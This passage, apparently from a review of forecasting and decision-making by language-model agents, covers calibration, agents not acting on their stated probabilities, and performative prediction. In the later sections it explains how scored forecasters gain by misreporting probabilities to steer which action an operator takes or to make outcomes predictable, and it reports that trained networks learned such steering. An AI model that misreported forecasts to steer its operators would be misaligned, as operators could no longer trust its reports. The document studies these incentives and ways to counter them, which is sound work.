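A proper score on the stated probability doesn't train the agent to choose this way, because the score depends only on that probability and the outcome. Suppose an agent states the true fault probabilities, 0.01 and 0.21, for the 900 routine and 100 risky changes from earlier. No forecaster with the same information could get a better expected Brier score. But if the agent then merges all 1,000 changes without review, the company pays 600 units instead of the 280 it would pay if the agent acted on the probabilities it stated.

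The agent's excess cost is therefore the sum of two parts:

The excess loss from a language model's action, compared with the best action, is the sum of two differences. The first is the loss from the action taken minus the loss from the action implied by the model's stated probability, which measures the effect of not acting on that probability. The second is the loss from the implied action minus the loss from the best action, which measures the effect of errors in the probability itself.

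The excess loss limits the second part, which is decision regret. The score doesn't limit the first part, so developers have to test the agent's choices as well as its forecasts.

### Choosing tasks when failure is costly

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments with programming tasks. In the first, they asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

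In the second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row. Each job paid $1 for working code and cost $1 for a failure. For each offer, the model stated its probability of success, accepted or declined, and saw the result if it had accepted. It could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every job would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the jobs it could complete would earn $0.50 per offer.

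The models' choices were largely consistent with their stated probabilities. For each level of past winnings, a single cut-off in stated probability reproduced nearly all of a model's decisions. An agent that cares only about expected profit would use a cut-off of 0.5, but all the models were risk averse and used higher cut-offs.

Barkan and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to overconfidence and don't estimate separately how much profit was lost to risk aversion. Overconfidence and risk aversion can also offset each other. Suppose an agent states 0.95 for jobs with a true success probability of 0.75, and 0.70 for jobs with a true probability of 0.25. With a cut-off of 0.5, it accepts every job and breaks even on average. With a risk-averse cut-off of 0.80, it accepts only the better half and earns $0.25 per offer, the most anyone could earn with this information. If a developer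 then corrected the probabilities but left the cut-off at 0.80, the agent would decline every job and earn nothing.

Some models, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, earned much more by the ninth offer, mainly because they accepted fewer jobs. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, although it had not become better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Declining jobs at random would not have raised its profit, so it was making better use of information it already had. GPT-4.1 kept accepting at almost the same rate, and its profit stayed near zero.

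The experiment may overstate both the risk aversion and the consistency, because the prompt told models to decline any job they weren't confident about, and the models gave the probability and the decision in the same line. A model could also choose first and state a number to match. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that stated confidence is more closely related to whether a model answers than to whether its answer is right. It also shows that wording alone can change the choice. GPT-4o declined 72% of the questions in a factual test under a cautious prompt and 35% under a neutral one. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses a more direct test, which keeps the model fixed and changes the penalty for errors. A model that acts on its probabilities should answer less often as the penalty rises.

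In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models fix bugs in real software and update their forecasts after every action. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others. The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### When the choice changes but the probability doesn't

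*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) found that models' choices did not match the probabilities they stated. Twelve models were asked whether a share price would be higher ten trading days later, which is close to a coin flip. They could give the client a probability, search the web, or decline on the grounds that nobody could know.

The models gave a forecast 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54.0% of the time when they also saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators. Yet the average distance between their stated probabilities and 50% grew only from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points. The forecasts they gave with the panel had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by always answering 50%.

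Aggarwal then tested whether the information in the panel mattered, using 24 questions about cryptocurrency prices.

| What the models saw | Share of responses that gave a forecast |
|---|---|
| A few market figures | 24.5% |
| Full panel, real data | 37.6% |
| Full panel, indicators taken from another date | 38.3% |
| Full panel, every figure taken from another date | 36.8% |

The false panels had about the same effect as the real one, but three Claude models accounted for nearly all of the increase. Four other models never gave a forecast, and three nearly always did, regardless of what they were shown.

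Giving a forecast is a low-risk action. A client who hears "52%" isn't badly misled, and with the full panel only 7.5% of responses gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50%. The prompt specified no penalties, so it didn't define a decision threshold. The study shows that a display can change whether some models answer while barely changing their probabilities, but it doesn't show that those models would take large risks.

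When the models first had to classify an unpredictable question, they recognised it as unpredictable 90% of the time with the full panel. Adding this step cut the share of forecasts from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough cut it only to 47.6%.

Aggarwal also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unpredictable questions, using 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers. The model then gave no forecasts on the original 40 share-price cases, with or without the panel, and still answered questions that the panel could settle. But the training did not make its stated probabilities reliable. The training examples used only two probabilities, 90% and 10%, and when the response format left no room for reasoning, the model answered the answerable questions with an average confidence of 84% but was right only 57% of the time. Under the same format,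 one model trained on a slightly smaller set of examples gave a forecast for all 48 unpredictable cryptocurrency and weather questions.

### Guessing instead of abstaining

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Progress in reducing hallucinations now affects how models rank. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of the Google model's gains on the firm's general index to fewer hallucinations. Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (November 2026) reports that, according to benchmarks, Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon was the least likely of the leading models to hallucinate.

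A high hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model ignores its own uncertainty. Suppose a right answer gains a point, a wrong one loses a point, and a model has a 0.6 chance of being right on each of 100 questions. It should answer them all, for an expected score of 20 points. All of its failures are then wrong answers rather than abstentions, so its hallucination rate is 100%. A model that always abstains has a hallucination rate of zero but also scores zero points. On the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a model with only about a billion parameters has the lowest rate, 1%.

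The test's overall score reflects both right and wrong answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 44, one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The Claude model answered the most questions correctly (67%), so GPT-6 Astra must have given fewer wrong answers. To find out whether a model guesses against its own judgement, a tester would also need its probability of being right on each question.

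### Right about the facts, wrong about the action

A growing family of "System One" models chooses among supplied options in a single pass and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested 17 fast systems, most of them System One models, and the reasoning model GPT-6.1 on 19,663 situations from household simulations, customer service, coding and other tasks. For each situation, they asked each system for the next action and, separately, for facts such as whether the last action had succeeded.

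Among the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. But in one of the simulators, 96% of the "wrong" actions GPT-6.1 chose after getting the facts right were as good as the official answer. The questions may also have left out relevant facts.

To rule out missing facts, Li and colleagues wrote 1,200 situations in which an ordered list of rules and four facts fully determined the action. JEV, a commercial System One model, answered nearly all the factual questions correctly. It always chose the right action when it saw only the facts, but did so 79.1% of the time when it had to work from the full history of events. It erred by skipping a rule that applied or by acting on a true fact that the rules didn't mention.

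In a customer service experiment, researchers changed one field in a record so that company policy required a different action. Four strong systems answered every factual question about the new records correctly but switched to the new action in only 22% to 57% of cases. A company that tested only whether a model had read the record correctly would miss this fault.

### Why good calibration can hide a lack of foresight

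An agent on a long task must repeatedly decide whether to continue, so it needs a way to detect when the current attempt is going wrong. Hathidara trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to state, at every step of a household simulation, the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. Four versions of the training, all with rewards based on the Brier score, lowered the model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12.

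Much of this gain came from learning that success was rare. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts lasted longer. An agent that always stated 0.057 would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054. Their forecasts were more clearly informative in the first three steps, where their Brier scores were between 0.137 and 0.157 and a constant forecast would score 0.161.

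A forecast that beats a constant forecast may still not help an agent decide when to stop. Suppose half of an agent's attempts are at an easy task, where 90% succeed, and half are at a hard one, where 10% succeed. If the agent always states 0.9 for the easy task and 0.1 for the hard one, it is perfectly calibrated, and it ranks a random successful attempt above a random failed one 90% of the time (counting ties as half). But it states the same probability for every attempt at the same task, so its forecasts don't distinguish the attempts that are failing from the others at that task.

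Hathidara's agents showed a similar pattern. Across all attempts, the trained agents gave successful attempts higher confidence than failed ones 74% to 79% of the time in the first three steps, up from 69% before training. There was no detectable improvement when only attempts at the same task were compared. Over whole attempts, a formula that lowered its confidence with each step ranked successes and failures at least as well as the trained agents. In a second simulation, TextWorld, the trained agent did get better at telling successes from failures at the same task, but only in the early steps.

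The trained agent could therefore help a company decide which tasks to hand to a human at the start, but there is less reason to trust its judgement about when to abandon an attempt.

Opposite errors can cancel when a tester pools early and late forecasts, just as they can inside a single bin. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models and found that this pooling hid overconfidence late in a task. They recommend measuring calibration separately at fixed points.

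Calibrated forecasts for each step of a task don't determine the chance of completing the whole task. Suppose a single flip of a fair coin decides both steps of a task, so each step has a success probability of 0.5. Multiplying the two forecasts gives 0.25. But the chance of completing the task is 0.5 if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

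A developer can instead have the model supply only the probability and let ordinary code choose the action. In the software example, the code would decline the task below 0.20, request a review between 0.20 and 0.95, and merge the change above 0.95. The action then always matches the stated probability, so the first part of the excess cost disappears.

One of Aggarwal's experiments supports this approach. Six open-weight models reported how much of an edge they had in predicting each answer. A threshold on these reports separated answerable questions from unpredictable ones with 83.7% accuracy. The models' own choices were right 67.9% of the time, or 73.9% excluding cases where they asked to search the web. The comparison somewhat favours the threshold, because Aggarwal reports the threshold that worked best.

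Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *this-that-model-1.0*, describe a small model that returns a probability for each option the calling program lists. They trained it on a mixture of log loss and Brier score so that the program can set a threshold and send uncertain cases elsewhere. On 68 recorded questions, its Brier score was 0.042, compared with 0.133 for JEV. Cheng and colleagues also point out that most hosted models don't provide such probabilities, so a program using those models would have to prompt them for a number.

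The probability must also refer to the right event. Suppose a model gives 0.90 to "the change is safe" and 0.10 to "the change is faulty". Code that picks the likelier option would merge the change, but a company that reviews changes when the probability of a fault is above 0.05 should review it.

An outside threshold can't correct a bad forecast. In the job-offer experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 stated probabilities that were too high but accepted only about half of the jobs. Code that accepted every job with a stated probability above 0.5 would probably have accepted more jobs and earned less profit. The developer would first have to recalibrate the probabilities using past jobs with known results.

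The systems that Li and colleagues tested differed greatly in calibration. Excluding two very inaccurate systems, the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 2.6% to 26.6%. Gemma-4-31B and Vega-27B were about equally accurate, at 79% and 78%, but Gemma's average confidence was 0.98 and Vega's was 0.51. If each system had to ask for help whenever its confidence was below 0.7, Gemma would rarely ask, while Vega would probably ask on most of its decisions.

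For JEV, which had an ECE of 6.8%, the same rule worked well on the 1,200 rule-based situations. When JEV's confidence was below 0.7, the program sent a second request that included JEV's answers to the factual questions. This raised accuracy from 79.1% to 93.2% and required a second request in 38% of cases. Sending a second request every time gave 96.8% accuracy, and having code apply the rules directly to JEV's factual answers gave 99.6%.

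That last method needs rules that a programmer can write down. In the household simulation, giving JEV the relevant facts raised its accuracy by about 5 percentage points, while telling it the next sub-goal raised accuracy by 16. JEV could identify that sub-goal itself only two thirds of the time.

Small changes in wording can also push a probability across a threshold. Artificial Analysis's index of decision models includes a test of whether a decision stays the same when the options are reordered or reworded. The code must control the action itself, because if the agent can merge a change without it, the company is again relying on the agent to follow its own forecast.

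## What if the forecast changes the outcome or decides which action is taken?

When a program switches on a safeguard because a forecast is high, the forecast changes the probability of the event it describes. Strict propriety assumes that this can't happen. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption openly in 1956: neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast may influence the event.

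Researchers call forecasts that break this assumption performative. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the word comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something, such as making a promise. Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea to machine learning in 2020. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) argues that such effects occur whenever a model's predictions concern people. Forecasts meant to improve safety are an obvious case, because their purpose is to get someone to prevent the predicted event.

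### A safeguard with no correct forecast

Suppose a system has a 0.60 probability of an incident. Whenever the forecast is at least 0.10, its operator switches on a safeguard that cuts the probability to 0.05. A forecast of 0.60 is then far too high because it triggers the safeguard, and a forecast of 0.05 is far too low because it leaves the safeguard off. The probability always ends up at 0.05 after a forecast of at least 0.10 and at 0.60 after a lower one, so no forecast can match the probability that results from it.

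There is still a forecast with the best expected score. If f(p) is the probability that results from the forecast p, the expected Brier score is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

| Forecast | Safeguard | Resulting probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | off | 0.60 | 0.543 |
| 0.099 | off | 0.60 | 0.491 |
| 0.10 | on | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| 0.60 | on | 0.05 | 0.350 |

The best forecast is 0.10, twice the resulting probability, and the log loss has the same optimum. The operator takes the right action, but anyone who reads the forecast as the actual risk will overestimate it.

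Here the forecaster can reduce even the second term, which comes from the event's randomness, and this may lead to false alarms. Suppose the probability without the safeguard is only 0.02, and the safeguard again divides it by 12. The honest forecast of 0.02 leaves the safeguard off and has an expected Brier score of 0.0196. A forecast of 0.10 switches it on and lowers the expected score to 0.0113. The operator then pays for a safeguard that it would not have wanted at a risk of 0.02.

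*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that strictly proper scores can reward experts for manipulating yes-or-no events. It proposes a class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

### When a self-consistent forecast exists

A forecast p is self-consistent if it equals f(p), the probability it brings about. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) use this as their standard of honesty in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. At least one self-consistent forecast exists whenever f is continuous. For a yes-or-no event, the curve f starts at or above the diagonal at p = 0 and ends at or below it at p = 1, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. The curve for the safeguard jumps over the diagonal, so no forecast is self-consistent there. If f is continuous and its slope stays between −c and c for some c below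 1, there is exactly one self-consistent forecast.

The operator could remove the jump by responding gradually. Suppose the chance of switching on the safeguard rises evenly from 0 at a forecast of 0.05 to 1 at a forecast of 0.15. The self-consistent forecast is then about 0.135, with an expected Brier score of 0.116. But a forecast of 0.15 always triggers the safeguard, which reduces the probability to 0.05 and gives a better expected score of 0.058. The forecast with the best expected score therefore needn't be self-consistent, even when the scoring rule is strictly proper and there is only one self-consistent forecast.

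Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper score avoids this problem. Suppose first that the event's probability always equals the forecast, so that f(p) = p. Every forecast is then self-consistent, and its expected loss is H(p), the part due to randomness. Since H is strictly concave, any forecast p* between 0 and 1 has a higher loss than some other forecast. Now pull all the resulting probabilities slightly towards p*, so that f(p) = (1 − α)p + αp* for a small α. This makes p* the only self-consistent forecast. Its loss is unchanged, and the other forecast's loss changes so little that it is still lower.

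For the Brier score, setting the derivative of the expected score to zero shows how far the best forecast strays:

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 1/2).

The error is therefore at most half the steepest slope of f. For the log loss, the limit is about 0.22 times that slope. The formula also shows that the best forecast is rarely honest, because the error is zero only if a small change in the forecast has no effect on the outcome or if the forecast is exactly 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a smooth f is drawn at random from a broad enough distribution, the best forecast is almost never self-consistent, except possibly when it assigns some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

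Suppose that forecasting a 0.30 probability of a bank run makes the actual probability 0.30, and that each percentage point added to the forecast raises the actual probability by 0.2 points. Forecasting 0.23 then gives the best expected Brier score, although the actual probability is 0.29. If each added point raises the actual probability by 0.5 points instead, forecasting 0 gives the best expected score, although the actual probability is then 0.15.

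Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes. The Euclidean distance between the best forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

For yes-or-no events, a developer who knows a limit on the slope of f can make the error as small as desired by using a scoring rule whose weight on each threshold grows exponentially with the threshold. However, with a slope of up to 0.5 and a permitted error of 0.01, such a rule gives a threshold of 2/3 about 4,000 times the weight of a threshold of 1/2. A model trained with it might estimate probabilities near 1/2 very poorly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee is similarly lopsided, and that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

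### Predictable is not the same as good

A different problem arises when several forecasts are self-consistent. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The resulting probability is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90 are all self-consistent. The table compares them with two others.

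| Forecast | Probability of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.240 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The forecasts of 0.10 and 0.90 have the same expected score, although one leaves the bank fairly safe and the other almost guarantees a run. The best score comes from announcing that a run is certain. With the log loss, the best forecast is about 0.97, which still makes a run very likely. Both scores measure only how well the forecast matches the outcome, not the harm a run does, so a forecast can score well by making a run nearly certain and therefore easy to predict.

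Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only an estimate of the excess loss, which removes the reward for predictability. For example, suppose the same forecast p applies to two independent cases with outcomes y₁ and y₂, and f(p) is the probability of the outcome when the forecast is p. The product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) then has an expected value of (p − f(p))², which has no term for the outcome's randomness. This score gives the forecaster a reason to choose a self-consistent forecast, but no reason to prefer 0.10 to 0.90 if both are self-consistent. The method also needs repeated cases, and a particular bank run happens at most once.

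### Forecasts for each possible action

The safeguard's operator could instead ask for two forecasts, one with the safeguard on and one with it off. The correct answers are 0.05 and 0.60, whatever the operator then does. Boeken and colleagues show that such conditional forecasts have a correct answer if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and if no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome.

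But the operator takes only one action, so only one of the forecasts can be scored against an outcome. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 how this rewards lying. Suppose a company can try one of two software fixes. Fix A works with probability 0.50 and fix B with probability 0.25. The company tries the fix with the higher forecast and scores that forecast with the log loss. If the forecaster is honest, the company tries A and the expected loss is 0.693. If the forecaster instead claims that A works with probability 0.20 and reports B honestly, the company tries B. B's outcome is easier to predict, so the expected loss falls to 0.562.

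Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the company always picks the action that looks best.

The same problem affects decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed for choosing between actions. Traders bet on what would happen under each action, and the organiser cancels all bets on the actions not taken. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. A trader who believes the true figures are 70% and 80% expects to profit only from raising the forecast for A to 70%, and that bet counts only if the manager hires A. The trader therefore gains by pushing the forecast for B below 70%, so that the manager hires A.

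### Taking every action with some probability

Chen and colleagues restore the incentive to forecast honestly by having the decision maker give every action a known, nonzero chance of being chosen, then divide the chosen action's score by that chance. If the company tries B only 10% of the time, it multiplies the score for B by 10. On average, each fix then adds its full expected loss to the total, however often the company tries it. The table shows the effect when the company tries the fix with the higher forecast 90% of the time.

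| Forecasts for A and B | Fix with the higher forecast | Loss if the company always tries that fix | Loss with random choice and reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.25 (honest) | A | 0.693 | 1.255 |
| 0.20 and 0.25 | B | 0.562 | 1.479 |

Lying still changes which fix the company is likely to try, but this no longer helps the forecaster.

Chen and colleagues prove that the randomness is necessary. If the company never takes a particular action, two forecasters who disagree only about that action expect the same reward from any given report, so no score can give both of them a strict incentive to be honest.

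If the operator randomises by leaving the safeguard off 1% of the time, the probability of an incident rises from 0.05 to 0.0555. The scores in those rare cases are also multiplied by 100, and Chen and colleagues show that the decision maker's worst-case payment grows without limit as the probability of an action approaches zero. Hudson (2024) adds in *Joint Scoring Rules* that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action at random, and that very small probabilities require enormous amounts of training data.

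### Paying the forecaster in shares

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), in *Decision Scoring Rules*, consider an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its result. The decision maker always follows the recommendation, so the choice of action is not random. They prove that a score which never rewards a bad recommendation can reveal only the recommended action's expected value to the decision maker. Rewarding accuracy about anything else in the outcome would lead the expert to recommend actions with predictable results.

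The scores that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose a working fix is worth 1 unit. An expert who forecasts p receives p shares for p²/2, and each share pays 1 unit if the fix works. If the true probability is s, the expected reward is sp − p²/2, which is highest at p = s, where it equals s²/2. The expert expects to earn 0.125 from fix A and only 0.031 from fix B, so it recommends A and reports 0.50. The expert's reward is half the RLCR reward (correctness minus the Brier score), so RLCR in effect gives a coding agent shares in its own fix, provided every working fix is worth the same.

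The restriction to expected value matters when there are more than two outcomes. A 10% chance of losing 10 units and a 1% chance of losing 100 have the same expected loss, so the expert has no strict incentive to say which one the company faces. The company must also be able to state what each outcome is worth, which Hudson considers difficult in general. Hudson also notes that the method can fail if the outcome changes the decision maker's values or ability to report them honestly.

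### Training only on past events

Most of the forecasting models described earlier trained on events that had already happened, so their forecasts during training could not change the outcomes. With live events, the incentive depends on the training method, and Oesterheld and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Some methods treat the observed outcome as fixed and calculate how a different forecast would have scored, which under suitable conditions leads to a self-consistent forecast. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, reinforce whichever forecasts scored well. If forecasts could affect their own outcomes, these methods would also reinforce forecasts that made the outcome more predictable.

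If training treats the outcome as fixed, which self-consistent forecast a model reaches depends on where it happens to start. In the bank example, a model that starts at 0.55 moves to 0.10, while one that starts at 0.65 moves to 0.90.

In the safeguard example, the forecast never settles. Updates raise it when it is below 0.10 and lower it when it is above, so it hovers around 0.10. The average incident rate also ends up near 0.10, which means the safeguard is off about 9% of the time. The forecasts would pass a calibration test whose bin covers both sides of 0.10.

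Past data also reflect past precautions. Suppose operators used to switch on the safeguard in every dangerous case. Incidents then occurred in only 5% of those cases, and a model trained on the records will forecast 0.05. If a new operator relies on this forecast and leaves the safeguard off, the probability of an incident rises to 0.60. Conditional forecasts solve this problem only if the records include comparable cases without the safeguard.

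Training a model on past events doesn't determine what it will do once it can affect outcomes. Hudson lists several ways the incentive to influence outcomes could return. A model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or developers might keep the models that score best in live use, which favours models that make events more predictable.

### Hiding the forecast

If nobody who can affect the event sees the forecast, the ordinary theorem applies again and the best forecast for the unguarded system is 0.60, but then the forecast can't trigger the safeguard.

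Armstrong and O'Rorke suggested in 2017 that an AI should forecast what would happen in a world its answer can't influence. A company could approximate this by withholding a random 1% of forecasts and scoring only those. The published forecasts would then estimate the risk if nobody responds, which an operator needs to know when deciding whether to respond. But the company would have to leave the safeguard off in the withheld cases, where the probability of an incident is 0.60, and it would learn from only 1% of cases. The forecasts also wouldn't estimate how well the safeguard works.

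Boeken and colleagues note that some forecasters of Covid-19 cases used a milder version, predicting only a short time ahead, before new public health measures could have much effect. This doesn't help when the response is fast, such as when a program switches on a safeguard.

### Scoring several forecasters together

Hudson's solution is to have two or more forecasters compete. Each makes a forecast for every action, and each one's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others. Steering the company towards a predictable action raises every forecaster's score equally, so it doesn't increase any forecaster's reward.

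Suppose two forecasters assess the fixes, and the company takes the higher forecast for each fix and tries the fix whose forecast is highest. If both forecasters give A a probability of 0.20 when its true chance of working is 0.50, the company tries B and both earn zero. But either forecaster could honestly report 0.50 for A. The company would then try A, and the honest forecaster would beat the other by 0.223 on average under the log loss. If one forecaster exaggerates B's chances, the company tries B, and the other forecaster wins by reporting B's chances honestly.

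Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the company takes its preferred action and gets honest forecasts for it. The company doesn't have to randomise or put a value on each outcome. Among scores that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones achieve this.

The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Hudson leaves the case where they have different information to future work. Choosing the most favourable forecast would then also tend to select actions that someone has overestimated. Forecasts for the actions the company doesn't choose remain largely unchecked unless it sometimes takes them anyway.

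### Have trained models learned to steer decisions?

Hudson trained small neural networks to forecast the outcomes of actions in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated decision maker usually chose actions whose forecasts looked good. The training used the log loss and deliberately included each forecast's effect on the decision. The networks became more accurate about the actions that the decision maker chose. Their accuracy across all actions improved at first, then became much worse. The decision maker's results stopped improving earlier than with zero-sum training, and at a lower level.

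The experiment shows that networks learn to steer decisions when training directly rewards it. It is not evidence that language models trained on past news events do the same, because their training doesn't reward steering.

Hudson also tried to remove the behaviour from networks that had already learned it. The behaviour decreased when training ignored the forecast's effect on the decision, as training on past events does. Zero-sum training between two differing forecasts from the same network reduced it faster and further, and gave the decision maker better results.
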